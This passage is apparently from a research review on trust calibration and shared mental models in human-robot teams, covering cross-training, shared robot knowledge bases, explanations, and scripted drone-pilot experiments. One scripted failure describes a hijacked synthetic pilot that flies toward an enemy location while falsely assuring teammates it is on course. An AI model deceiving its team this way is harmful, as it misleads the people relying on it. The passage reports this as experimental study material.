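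The two searchers also regain trust differently. If each success has a weight of 1, the first searcher needs nine successes to regain half of the lost trust and 45 to return to 0.90. The second needs ten successes in clear air to bring her average trust back to 0.80, while her trust in the rover in smoke stays at 0.20.

The example assumes that she keeps the two beliefs completely separate, but the participants in Soh and colleagues' study did not. If a fifth of the failure's weight also counts toward her belief about clear air, that belief falls to 9/11 and her average to 0.69. If all of it counts, her average falls to 0.52. Knowing about smoke therefore helps only to the extent that she treats a failure in smoke as irrelevant elsewhere.

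Long experience could keep trust steady without this knowledge. A searcher at Beta(90, 10) also trusts the rover at 0.90, but the same failure lowers her trust only to 0.86. An experienced team whose trust barely moves may therefore have a better mental model of the robot, or just a longer record of successes with it.

### When the shared model is wrong

Now suppose that smoke had nothing to do with the failure. The rover has a loose connector, and from now on it will fail on half of all calls, with or without smoke. The first searcher's trust of 0.60 is close to the rover's actual reliability. The second searcher's belief that smoke caused the failure has kept her from learning about the fault, so she still trusts the rover at 0.90 in clear air, which is dangerous overtrust.

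If the rover fails in clear air and she counts it as a clear-air failure, her trust there will drop to 0.60 and she will learn from it. But she may decide that a little smoke must have drifted in. In a team where everyone blames the smoke, nobody has a reason to object, and agreement can make the explanation seem better supported than it is. Members with conflicting explanations might have argued and checked the rover. An easy test would be to call it several times in a clear and safe room, because a connector that fails half the time could still work on a single call.

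A shared mistake can also make a team trust a robot too little. If the team takes a one-off problem with smoke for a general fault, everyone may stop using a rover that works well in most of the building.

Experience often corrects such errors. In *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, drivers with wrong or incomplete mental models moved towards a realistic view as they used the system, but the more effort it took to update the model, the lower their trust and acceptance. Those drivers experienced the system's limits directly. A commander who hears about the rover only from colleagues with the same wrong explanation might take longer to find out that it was wrong.

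### Calibrating trust over months and years

Teammates thus have to keep their mental model of the robot up to date. De Visser and colleagues use the term "longitudinal" trust calibration for how teammates adjust their trust over months or years of working together. Some of this adjustment happens passively, as people watch what the robot does. In their theory, a robot could also play an active part by predicting when its behaviour will fall short of a person's expectations and warning her first. This would lower her trust before the failure, which they call trust dampening.

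They sort the possible outcomes as engineers sort the results of an alarm:

| | The robot fails | The robot does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| It gave a warning | Hit: the robot can refer back to the lowered expectations | False alarm: the robot may have downgraded itself for nothing |
| It gave no warning | Miss: trust most needs repair | Correct rejection: no special action needed |

A false alarm may help by prompting the person to guide the robot more closely, but repeated false alarms could lower trust over time. If a rover warns of trouble before every room, its warnings also do not help the searcher tell smoke from clear air. Dampening can therefore protect calibrated trust only if the robot predicts its own failures fairly well. It would not work for the loose connector, because a robot cannot warn anyone about a fault it has not detected. Training can also lower expectations, and it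 does not depend on a well-timed warning.

de Visser and colleagues also propose that partners build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill from their past dealings. A partnership with plenty of it could absorb a failure that would shake a poorer one. They took the idea partly from research on couples, in which a surplus of positive over negative behaviour predicted how relationships turned out. It resembles a large α in the Beta model, except that goodwill also comes from social exchanges such as jokes and apologies, and not only from work well done. Goodwill could make trust more stable without making it more accurate. The theory comes with ten propositions for researchers to test, but the paper reports no experiment of its own.

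### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt think a team needs only enough trust for the task, and can achieve this by raising its trust, lowering it or giving a person more control of the robot. They think a team won't be able to trust a robot enough to let it make some morally difficult choices alone, such as whether to keep watching a target building or help a civilian leave, so a person has to take over.

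The two invented searchers show why it matters to hold separate beliefs about the rover in clear air and in smoke. Suppose a task requires trust of at least 0.70 before anyone sends the rover alone. After the failure, the first searcher's trust is 0.60 everywhere, so he stops using the rover even in clear air, where it works well. If the task requires only 0.50, he sends it everywhere, including into smoke. The second searcher sends it into clear air and keeps it out of smoke under either threshold. If smoke really is the problem, she makes the better choice both times, because she relies on her trust in each condition rather than her average trust of 0.76.

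Webb and Hunt recommend that teams write a "concept of operations" that sets out how much the robot may do alone, when a person takes control, what the robot must report and who is responsible for what. They expect it to raise trust before the mission, partly by helping people form shared mental models. After a failure, it could also help the team work out whether equipment broke, somebody stepped outside their role, or the plan was at fault. The team would then be less likely to go on sharing a wrong explanation.

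During a mission, the team would also need to know when trust was slipping. Webb and Hunt suggest watching how closely people and robots move in step. In the Bristol search, this synchrony correlated with the change in people's trust in the rover they used most. But those searchers had no concept of operations, and the experiment did not compare aiming for sufficient trust with aiming for maximal trust. A team would still need a way to judge how much trust a task requires.

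## Does building a shared mental model with a robot raise trust in it?

The searcher who knew about the smoke had an accurate mental model of her rover, but the rover had not learned what she was likely to do or what she wanted from it, so they did not fully share a model. Engineers have tried several ways of building shared models, but they have not always asked people afterwards how much they trusted the machine.

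### Swapping jobs with a robot

Human teams sometimes cross-train, with members learning one another's jobs. They can hear a job explained, watch a teammate do it, or swap roles and do it themselves. Of the three, swapping roles has the strongest link with better team performance. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) adapted role swapping for a person and an industrial robot in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*.

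Their test job was simple. The person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws before any drilling starts, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next, so the robot has to learn what its partner prefers. It keeps its knowledge in a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task with four parts:

- States are the arrangements the workbench can be in, such as "one screw placed, none drilled".
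- Actions are the things the robot can do, such as drilling a screw or waiting.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and the robot's action.
- Rewards are numbers that show how desirable each action is in each state.

"Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened before. The robot uses the four parts to compute a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state to collect the most reward over time. The policy represents the robot's role. The transition probabilities represent the person's role, because in this version of the model only her choices make the next state uncertain.

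Training alternates between two phases. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills, as they will in the real job. The robot records what she does in each state and updates the transition probabilities, so it learns what she will do. In the rotation phase, they swap roles. Whenever she drills in a given state, the robot adds a fixed bonus to the reward for that action in that state, and afterwards it recomputes its policy. It learns from this what she wants it to do. The robot also places screws the way it predicts she would, so she can see what it has learned about her.

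### Measuring the match

Nikolaidis and Shah used two measures of how well the models of person and robot fit together. One is the entropy rate, which captures the robot's uncertainty about the person's next move:

*H* = −Σₛ μ(*s*) Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, π(*s*), *s*′) log *T*(*s*, π(*s*), *s*′).

Here *T* is the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ when the robot takes the action π(*s*) that the person prefers, and μ(*s*) is how often state *s* occurs. The inner sum gives the uncertainty in one state, and the outer sum averages it over the job.

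An invented example shows how training lowers the robot's uncertainty about what a person will do next. With one screw in place, the robot starts by treating the person as equally likely to place another or wait. It gives this guess the weight of four earlier observations, two of each action. Over three rounds, she places another screw every time. The robot's estimate of the probability that she will do so rises from 2/4 (0.50) to 5/7 (0.71), and its uncertainty in that state falls from 1 bit to 0.86, where zero would mean certainty. A low value shows only that the robot's predictions are confident, and they may still be wrong.

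The other measure compares plans. After training, each participant went through the job one arrangement at a time and chose the drilling action they wanted from the robot. The score is

drilling actions on which the person's plan and the robot's policy agree ÷ drilling actions the job requires.

If the robot would drill two of three screws when the person wants and the third too late, the score is 0.67.

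According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, it is still unclear how to quantify the models that people and AI agents share. The cross-training study offers one way, but it compares only the order and timing of drilling, so two partners could score 1.0 even if neither partner's model included the possibility of the drill jamming.

Researchers can also look for mismatches without stopping the team to ask questions. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* describes work by Seo and colleagues, who inferred from team members' actions in simulated healthcare scenarios whether their mental models had diverged. The method needs a detailed description of the task and of how each member would behave under a given model, which is easier to write for a simple task involving three screws than for a response to a building fire.

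### The place-and-drill experiment

Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT. Each participant first described how they would like to do the job, and the researchers started the robot with a clearly different policy so that it wouldn't match anyone's preferences by chance. Participants trained with a virtual version of the robot, called Abbie, before doing the job with the real one.

One group cross-trained with the robot. The comparison group kept the same roles throughout and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, a standard way of teaching a machine by reinforcement learning. The table gives group averages, with questionnaire answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The times come from the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one.

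| | Cross-training | Giving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the person's plan and the robot's policy | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| "Abbie is trustworthy" | 4.05 | 3.00 |
| Abbie followed my preference in the real task | 4.74 | 3.12 |
| Time with both moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
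| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The entropy rate also fell further with cross-training, among the 28 people who did not change their preference. The person and the robot moved at the same time for 71% longer with cross-training. Nikolaidis and Shah report that cross-trained people waited 41% less, but their averages show a 29% reduction; the comparison group waited 41% more than the cross-trained group.

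Trust and fluent teamwork may have reinforced each other. Nikolaidis and Shah suggest that people who trusted Abbie more were more willing to act while it was moving. Some people in the comparison group stood back from the moving robot, and some waited because they did not know what it would do next. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how comfortable they said they felt working close to it.

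The experiment is good evidence that cross-training led to higher trust than the alternative, but weaker evidence that a shared mental model was the reason. Abbie more often did what people wanted if they had cross-trained with it, and a robot that had learned their preferences without a role swap might have received the same trust ratings. The comparison group's lower trust may also have been well calibrated, since their robot's policy differed from their plan on about a quarter of the drilling actions.

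The groups also differed in ways other than the role swap. A person who takes over the drilling shows the robot the right action, whereas the robot can learn from a "bad" rating only that one action was wrong. The robots used different learning algorithms too. To isolate the effect of understanding the robot's job, an experimenter would have to give both groups equally well-behaved robots and let only one group practise drilling.

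Nikolaidis and Shah never made Abbie fail on purpose. In the comparison group, Abbie sometimes learned the wrong preference and kept people waiting or confused them. But they were asked about trust only after the task was over, so we can't tell from the study whether their trust fell after those moments or later recovered.

The model also would not have helped the pair foresee a breakdown, because it treats the person's choices as the only thing that can vary and so assumes that the drill works every time. Nikolaidis and Shah note that it could be extended to cover uncertainty in the robot's own actions. A rover with such a model might record that its calls for help often fail behind concrete, which a search team needs to know.

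The method may be better at catching human mistakes. Within the cross-training group, the entropy rate after the last round differed significantly between people who had kept their preference and those who had switched. The journal version of the study, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), discusses using the measure during work to detect human errors.

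### Three-member teams in NeoCITIES

Bigger teams with changing tasks have more need to talk than a pair with three screws. In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble and colleagues (2022) studied teams of three, none of which included a robot, in NeoCITIES, a computer simulation of emergency response in which members allocate scarce resources under time pressure. The teams had either three people, two people and one AI member, or one person and two AI members.

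Shared understanding developed similarly in all-human and human-AI teams. It grew over repeated rounds of work, and communication sped it up. In the human-AI teams, messages about actions and openly stated goals were particularly helpful. People can often guess a human colleague's goal but may be less able to guess an AI's, which would explain why stating goals mattered more in these teams.

Schelble and colleagues looked separately at how similar team members' mental models were and how much shared understanding people felt their team had. People in mixed human-AI teams felt they had less shared understanding than people in all-human teams did, and the similarity of their mental models was inconsistent. They also trusted their AI teammates less than people in all-human teams trusted one another. Trust was lower still among people whose teammates were all AI.

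The similarity results are hard to interpret because the researchers could not assess the agents' mental models, as the review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) points out. In a team of one person and two AI members, that leaves only the person's model to examine, so "similarity" cannot mean the same thing there as it does among three people. The cross-training study avoided this problem because its researchers had built the robot's model and could read it directly.

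*Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta, 2024) found the same gap in trust when it compared 247 teams of two. People judged an AI partner less trustworthy than a human one, which lowered their trust in it. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024), a review, reports that trust in AI tends to decline over time as people discover that they overestimated the AI. In that case, a better mental model would justifiably lower trust.

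Teams can perform well even when trust is low. In *I See You*, another NeoCITIES experiment, mixed teams outperformed all-human ones, and teams with more than one agent did best. The experiment also varied how much members knew about one another's locations. When members knew more, mental models tended to be more similar in mixed teams and less similar in all-human teams, but the follow-up tests were inconclusive.

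### Robots that share a model with each other

Robots on the same team can share knowledge with each other far more completely than people can, because engineers can connect them to the same memory. Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams (2017), in *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams*, described what such a memory might hold, including what each agent can do, is doing, must do and may do. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, built a version and tested it with people.

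Each participant played an astronaut orbiting Mars, in a room with virtual-reality projections on its walls. The main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover on the surface announced their coordinates. Meanwhile, fuel tubes on the ship kept breaking. The participant had to switch off each damaged tube, wait for one of two simulated robots to repair it, and switch it back on. The robots acted autonomously and took spoken commands.

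For half of the participants, the two robots shared a knowledge base, so each always had the other's location and the state of every tube either had visited. For the other half, each robot had its own knowledge base. These participants could tell one robot what the other was doing, but they seldom did. Their robots were more likely to end up in the same wing of the ship or to travel to a wing the other had just finished, and each such trip wasted about 30 seconds.

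| | Shared knowledge base | Separate knowledge bases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the map task | 81% | 63% |
| Length of the session | 689 s | 516 s |
| Score (length × accuracy) | 9.51 | 5.60 |
| Tubes repaired | 54% | 35% |
| Average time to repair a tube | 138 s | 160 s |

A longer session was better, because the simulation ended soonest for people who repaired nothing. Every difference except the one in repair time was significant. Ten of the 13 people whose robots shared knowledge earned a performance bonus, compared with four of 13 in the other group. Workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups. Gervits and colleagues had predicted the workload result because they expected people to put any effort they saved back into the map.

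The analysis covers 26 of the 36 participants. Two were left out because of technical problems. Gervits and colleagues excluded the other eight for finishing close to the minimum time or scoring zero on the map, which they took as a sign that these people had not followed instructions. Excluding people for low scores can distort a comparison of scores, especially with groups this small.

The study reports nothing about trust, although the robots made enough errors to study how they affected it. In both groups, the robots correctly interpreted only about half of people's instructions. Having to repeat every other command might make participants trust the robots less, and it would be useful to know whether those with better-coordinated robots were more forgiving of the errors.

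This model was also incomplete as one shared between person and robot, because the robots stored nothing about what the person knew or intended. But agreement between the robots could still matter to the person. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, studied a person in charge of two AI agents and found that the joint work suffered when the agents had incompatible models.

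When two robots share a memory, an error by one can mislead both. If one robot wrongly records a damaged tube as repaired, the other will skip it too, and the person cannot discover the mistake by asking both. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* warns that records can also become outdated. For example, a note that a corridor is clear stays in the database after the ceiling has collapsed.

### Explanations and better predictions

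People can also learn how robots make decisions from what the robots say about themselves. Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, tested this in teams whose members could ask one another to take over tasks. In such a team, a refusal without a reason is ambiguous because the agent may lack the skill, be too busy or be too far away. A person who doesn't know the reason learns little about her teammate, much like the Bristol participants who had to guess why a rover was silent.

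The researchers first tested teams of five software agents, with no people, making a simulated round of a damaged ship. Agents with perfect knowledge of one another's skills passed each task to the one that could do it best. They finished an easy scenario in 46% less time than agents that kept to a fixed division of work, and a difficult one in 43% less. Agents that also considered distance and workload were somewhat slower than those that considered only skill, possibly because the researchers had set the thresholds badly.

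Then 44 people worked in teams with two simulated agents, and the analysis covers 36 of them. Each person did the ship task and a simulated search for victims in collapsed buildings. The agents explained why they requested, accepted or declined a handover in only one of the two tasks. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants new situations and asked, for example, whether an agent called HAL would accept a request and why.

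People predicted the agents better after hearing explanations, scoring 0.74 on average compared with 0.59, where 1 means every answer was right. They also gave more valid reasons (7.67 per person compared with 4.67) and mentioned workload about twice as often. But explanations did not help them name the best agent for a task or the best task for an agent, so they had learned more about how the agents decided than about what the agents were good at.

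Participants who had heard no explanations were right less often than those who had, but about as certain of their predictions. That could be dangerous when something breaks, because someone who is wrong about a robot but feels sure has no reason to check before relying on it.

Schadd and colleagues conclude that the more accurate mental models did not make the teams perform better, but they base this on people's ratings of how the work felt. They do not report whether the teams with explaining agents finished sooner or rescued more victims. People rated the collaboration as equally fluent with and without explanations. For mental effort, the paper's table of results shows a significant difference between the conditions, but the text reports none. The study did not measure trust.

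The result may have been flat partly because people did not need their new knowledge. In the ship task, a participant could ignore the agents' skills and repair everything alone, though more slowly. The software agents benefited from accurate models because they were programmed to use them.

### From understanding to trust

Few studies have measured a mental model and trust in the same people. Hanna and Richards (2018) measured both in a study of people and virtual agents, *The impact of multimodal communication on a shared mental model*. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that they found people with better shared mental models also trusted their artificial teammate more. Trust was associated with commitment to the task, which was associated with better performance.

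These are correlations. People who understand an agent may come to trust it, but people who already trust it may also give it more attention and so understand it better. A smaller study, Graesel's student thesis *Trust in Artificial Intelligence?*, found that the match between mental models did not predict people's initial trust in an AI agent. Initial trust may depend more on reputation and appearance, as the swift trust model suggests, so mental models may explain little of it until people have worked with the agent for a while.

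A better mental model can also lower trust, as it should when a person learns that a robot does part of its job badly. Cross-training raised trust in Abbie, but the robot had also become better at its job. If it had stayed just as bad at following people's plans, a clearer view of what it was doing might have lowered their ratings.

Even where training raises trust, it may not make trust more stable. Suppose Abbie's drill jams, and a cross-trained worker's trust falls from 4.0 to 3.0, while the trust of a worker who trained the robot with rewards falls from 3.0 to 2.8. The cross-trained worker still trusts Abbie more, but her trust has fallen five times as much. The jam may surprise her more because she practised with a robot that came to do almost exactly what she wanted. Or her trust might hardly fall, because she did the drilling herself in training and can see that the robot chose the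 right moment and only the tool failed. Nikolaidis and Shah's results are consistent with both outcomes, since the drill never jammed in their experiment.

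## Does preparing a team for failure keep its trust steady?

A group centred on Arizona State University has run experiments with a simulated drone whose pilot fails on a schedule set in advance. In one experiment, the researchers prepared some teams for failure and not others. The experiments are Wizard of Oz studies, so participants believe they are typing messages to a computer program when a person is actually replying. The researchers asked about trust more than once but did not measure shared mental models.

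### A drone with a scripted pilot

The team photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera. For each target, the navigator first sends the pilot the speed and altitude limits near it. The pilot and photographer then agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera, and the photographer tells the others whether the photo is good enough to move on. Everyone communicates by text chat. Two participants act as navigator and photographer, while an experimenter in another room plays the pilot from a script, using a limited vocabulary like that of a real software pilot from an earlier experiment.

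Beliefs about the pilot can change how a team works. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes an experiment with 20 teams, all of which had an ordinary participant as the pilot. In half of the teams, the researchers told the other two members that the pilot was synthetic. Those teams liked the pilot more, but they planned less and photographed targets less efficiently than teams that knew they were working with a person.

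The group first followed trust over a series of failures in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), which did not compare types of training. Twenty-two teams flew four missions in one session and six more a week or two later. On a five-point scale, average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the fourth mission to 3.54 after the tenth. McNeese and colleagues call the fall significant, although their table gives a p-value of .051, just above the usual threshold of .05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) Failures began in the second mission, so trust may already have fallen before the first questionnaire. The study also had no comparison group with a faultless pilot, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the fall.

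McNeese and colleagues also report that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than the other teams. The evidence is thin. It comes from one of 25 questions, about whether participants would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Low-performing teams averaged 3.31, medium-performing teams 4.35 and high-performing teams 3.79, and only the difference between low and medium was significant. Poor results might also have lowered trust, rather than low trust causing poor results.

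Before designing a training programme, the researchers compared the three most effective and three least effective teams from an earlier experiment in the simulator. They concluded that people had to persist with the pilot to work through its failures. Six teams are very few, and the experimenters had partly built this result into the task, because a confused pilot would understand only if its teammates kept sending the correct information. Still, the comparison gave the researchers a practical idea of useful trust, in which people would notice that the pilot had gone wrong but keep working with it.

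### Three ways to train a team

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested this idea with 60 participants in 30 teams. Ten teams received each of three kinds of training. A session lasted about seven hours and began with a 30-minute slideshow and a 40-minute training mission, followed by five 40-minute missions with 11 to 13 targets each. The first of these five had no failures, and the other four had two each. Participants rated their trust after the first and fifth missions.

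The control teams learned their controls, their roles and the routine for taking a photo. Their slides described the pilot as a synthetic teammate with limited language.

Calibration training aimed to give people realistic expectations of the pilot. Participants also learned from the slides that the pilot was "still in development", was prone to mistakes and malfunctions, and required persistence to work with. During the training mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told participants to send their message again because the pilot might be malfunctioning. This resembles the trust dampening that de Visser and colleagues propose, but here the trainers gave the warning, and they did not say when a failure would happen.

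Coordination training encouraged participants to share information promptly. The slides showed what each teammate could see on their screens and encouraged participants to pass on what the others needed. In the training mission, the pilot set an example by waiting only 20 seconds, instead of the usual 60, before sending or requesting information.

This method came from an earlier experiment in which a trained experimenter acted as pilot and prompted the others at the right moments throughout. Those teams did better than teams with an ordinary participant or a software program as pilot. The researchers attribute the benefit to entrainment, in which teammates come to match the timing and content of one another's messages. Johnson and colleagues wanted to know whether a single mission with a good example would have a lasting effect.

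They expected coordination training to help with automation failures, where information has to reach someone who has lost it. They expected calibration training to help with autonomy failures and to keep trust steadier.

### The failures

Teams had between five and a half and ten minutes to overcome each failure.

| Mission | What went wrong | Type | Way to overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The photographer's flight data disappeared | Automation | Send the data from another screen |
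| 2 | The pilot did not understand messages and kept asking | Autonomy | Keep sending correct information |
| 3 | The pilot's flight data disappeared | Automation | Send the data from another screen |
| 3 | The pilot applied the wrong airspeed and altitude | Autonomy | Keep sending correct information |
| 4 | The pilot lost some data and left before the photo | Both | Supply the data and correct the pilot |
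| 4 | The photographer could not send messages to the pilot | Automation | Go through the navigator |
| 5 | The participants' screens lost power one after another | Automation | Exchange the settings early |
| 5 | An attacker hijacked the pilot | Autonomy | Report it on a separate channel |

In the first autonomy failure, the navigator could send the pilot an airspeed, and the pilot might ask for it again. The team had seven minutes to get the information across by repeating it, and the failure counted as overcome only if the team also took a good photo.

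When communications were cut in the fourth mission, the photographer saw an error message each time they tried to write to the pilot. The pilot's messages still reached the photographer, and its link to the navigator worked, so the team could relay messages through the navigator. The Bristol participants had no such workaround and could only wait for their link to return.

In the final failure, the pilot flew towards an enemy location while assuring its teammates that it was going to the right one. Unlike with the pilot's other errors, persisting with it was no use, and someone had to stop believing it and report the problem. Johnson and colleagues count this attack as an autonomy failure, whereas McNeese and colleagues had put such attacks in a separate category. In that earlier study, teams overcame 64% of autonomy failures but only 41% of attacks.

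### Trust and performance came apart

The teams that kept their trust in the pilot were not the ones that dealt best with its failures.

| Outcome | Calibration compared with control | Coordination compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming autonomy failures | No significant improvement | Better (p = .024) |
| Overcoming automation failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
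| Efficiency at targets | No significant difference (p = .173) | Better (p = .007) |
| Anticipation ratio | No significant difference (p = .517) | Higher (p = .030) |
| "I trusted the pilot" after mission 5 | Higher (p = .002) | No significant difference (p = .164) |

The calibration group agreed with "I trusted the pilot" about as much after the last mission as after the first. The groups' ratings changed differently over time (F(2, 25) = 6.67, p = .005). After the fifth mission, the calibration group trusted the pilot more than the coordination group did, though the difference was only just significant (p = .049).

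The anticipation ratio is the number of pieces of information that team members send divided by the number they request. If a team requests 60 pieces and increases the number it sends from 90 to 120, its ratio rises from 1.5 to 2. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2020) report in *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions* that coordination-trained teams sent more information, while all three groups made requests about equally often. The extra sending seemed to decline over time, so the pilot's example may need repeating.

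A higher ratio is not always better. In the same simulator, *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* found that requests for information were particularly important to success during failures. A photographer whose screen has gone blank has to ask for the missing data if nobody else has noticed.

Coordination training helped teams with autonomy failures, which it was not designed for. Johnson and colleagues suggest that automation failures required teams to find new routes for information, whereas the training had only made them quicker at the routine exchange. In autonomy failures, sending information readily may have been enough to get through to a confused pilot. The evidence for this benefit is modest because each group faced only 30 autonomy failures, three per team.

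The gain in efficiency may also be less certain than it looks. Johnson and colleagues timed how long teams took to photograph each target, and their statistical test treated hundreds of targets as independent evidence about training. But only 30 teams took part, and targets photographed by the same team are not independent.

Steadier trust did not improve performance, perhaps because participants had no real choice about using the pilot. Nobody else could fly the drone, so during an autonomy failure participants could only keep working with the pilot or give up. Johnson and colleagues think calibrated trust would matter more when people can choose between relying on the machine and doing the job another way.

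The results also weaken the earlier study as evidence that trust improves performance. Calibration training kept the trust rating higher without a detectable gain in performance, and coordination training improved performance while trust stayed close to the control group's. If trusting teams in the earlier study did perform better, success may have made them more trusting.

### One question or eight

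The finding of steadier trust comes from a single question. Participants also completed a 16-question scale about benevolence, ability and integrity, with eight questions per teammate. On the eight questions about the pilot, changes in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .214).

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the training changed people's overall impression of trust without much affecting these separate judgements. That is possible, but the scale result is too imprecise to show that the training had no effect on them. Training accounted for about 35% of the variation between teams in how the single rating changed, and about 12% in how the scale changed. By convention, 6% is a medium effect. With so few teams, an effect of 12% can easily fail to reach significance, and effects that do reach it are likely to be overestimated.

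The choice of questions may matter too. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that questionnaires written for human colleagues or for automation may miss what is specific to a mixed team. The statement "I trusted the pilot" lets each person decide what trust means, and questions about a program's benevolence may seem odd to some people. Neither measure is clearly the right one, so finding the effect on only one of them weakens the evidence.

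The number of teams included in the analysis of the ratings is also uncertain. In this kind of test, the second number in brackets after F should equal the number of teams minus the number of groups. A value of 25 with three groups implies 28 teams, so the ratings of two teams seem to be missing. If both teams were in the same group, that group had ratings from only eight teams. For the anticipation ratio, the second number is 30, which would require 33 teams, more than took part.

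Johnson and colleagues then compared the groups in pairs without adjusting for the number of comparisons. This is defensible with exactly three groups if the overall test is significant first, but it does not correct for testing several outcomes. A stricter rule would divide the .05 threshold by the three comparisons, giving .017. The trust difference between calibration and control would still be significant (p = .002), but the difference between calibration and coordination would not.

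### What the two ratings can show

People first rated the pilot after both the training and a mission without failures, so the study cannot show whether calibration training lowered their initial trust. Johnson and colleagues attribute the steadier trust to lower expectations, but they report a significant difference between the groups only after the fifth mission. The training may have lowered trust at first, and 40 minutes of faultless flying may then have raised it again. The training may equally have kept trust steadier by giving people an explanation for the failures.

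The study measured trust only twice, so it could have missed a fall and a recovery in between. The second rating also came soon after the hijacking, when the pilot had been sending false messages about its destination. The other groups may have lost some of their trust because of that deception, and they might have regained it with another mission.

The training could have changed how participants rated the pilot as well as how much they trusted it. Suppose two participants have had the same experience with it. One compares it with a finished product and gives it a 3. The other has heard it is still in development and gives it a 4 for doing well at that stage, though both might rely on it equally. The same researchers who asked about trust had also told the calibration group that mistakes were normal, so some participants may have thought it unreasonable to mark the pilot down for its mistakes.

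Steady trust can also be poorly calibrated, and Johnson and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the pilot's actual reliability. In the last four missions, the pilot was at fault in four of the eight failures, counting the mixed one, and the teams had up to 48 targets to photograph. If each fault affected one target, the pilot worked properly at more than nine out of ten. By that measure, trust that hardly changed could be about right, and the control group's lower trust could be an overreaction. But one of the four faults was flying towards the enemy, and a real team could lose its aircraft that way. Five-point ratings of agreement can't show how much trust is justified by such a record.

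### A shared mental model or two people's lower expectations?

In calibration training, both participants learned that the pilot made mistakes and that they should repeat a message if it did not respond. Because they learned the same things, their beliefs about the pilot may have become more alike. These two points are a small part of a mental model, and the second is a simple rule for how to act.

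The training told them little about how the pilot worked. They did not learn which messages it might misunderstand, or that it might accept a message and then apply the wrong settings. They could therefore expect trouble in general, but could not predict a particular failure or tell when the pilot was still reliable. By contrast, a searcher who knows that her rover fails in smoke can predict that failure and knows where she can still rely on the rover.

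Coordination training contained more of what researchers usually mean by a shared model of the team. It taught participants what each member could see and what the others needed, and the pilot's behaviour reinforced this. If such knowledge were enough to protect trust, the coordination group should have kept its trust better than the control group, but the difference was not significant. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because Johnson and colleagues did not test what participants had learned about one another.

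The pilot did not learn, because the hidden experimenter followed a script. A real agent that learned during the missions might have misunderstood less, and trust might then have risen because the agent had improved.

A simpler explanation is that the training forewarned each teammate individually, much as Kraus et al. forewarned lone drivers, although the drone teams heard only a general warning, not a specific cause. The drone teams also got a demonstration and advice to persist, so it is unclear which part of the training mattered. Giving some teams the warning without the advice would help separate the effects of those two parts. To test for a shared model, researchers could ask each partner, before any failure, to predict the pilot's response to a given message, then see whether pairs who agree and are right lose less trust.

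### Other ways of preparing for failure

In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) later analysed the same 30 teams, using second-by-second records of messages, controls and the drone's movements to measure how much a team's pattern of activity changed. The patterns changed more during failures than during routine flying, but the amount of change did not differ significantly between the three kinds of training. Because the analysis used the same teams, it is not an independent replication of the trust result.

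Grimm and colleagues also checked whether teams that reorganised faster performed better. In the calibration group, they did for some measures during automation failures, but not during the autonomy failures that the training was meant to address. With about ten teams in each group and many correlations, some of these patterns could easily be chance.

Teams can also prepare through perturbation training, in which trainers disrupt a task so that the team has to find another way to coordinate. They might, for example, block the usual line of communication. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that this training has worked well, that it did better than cross-training in some direct comparisons, and that it may make teams more resilient. Johnson and colleagues designed their coordination training as an alternative, to see what the agent's own behaviour could teach. But when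 the automation failed, their teams seem to have lacked practice at finding other ways to coordinate.

The case for perturbation training rests on coordination and performance, and its effect on trust is uncertain. A team that has already rerouted messages around a dead link might treat the next one as a nuisance and trust the robot as much as before. If the team only watches the robot fail, with no explanation, the practice may do as little for trust as it did for the drivers who rehearsed a malfunction without learning its cause.

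## Which ways of communicating protect trust during and after a failure?

Coordination training got the drone teams to send one another more information, but it did not keep their trust in the pilot significantly steadier than ordinary training did. The training targeted routine messages between teammates. A robot can also speak when it fails, and people and robots coordinate without words as they move around each other. Researchers have looked for links between trust and all three kinds of communication, and the evidence is strongest for what the robot says when it fails.

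### Sending information before anyone asks

If a searcher sees that a staircase has collapsed, she might radio the medic who was about to use it. She needs some idea of where he is going to do this, so researchers often treat unrequested messages as a sign of a shared mental model. The warning may also give the medic a reason to trust her, because it shows that she is thinking about what he needs.

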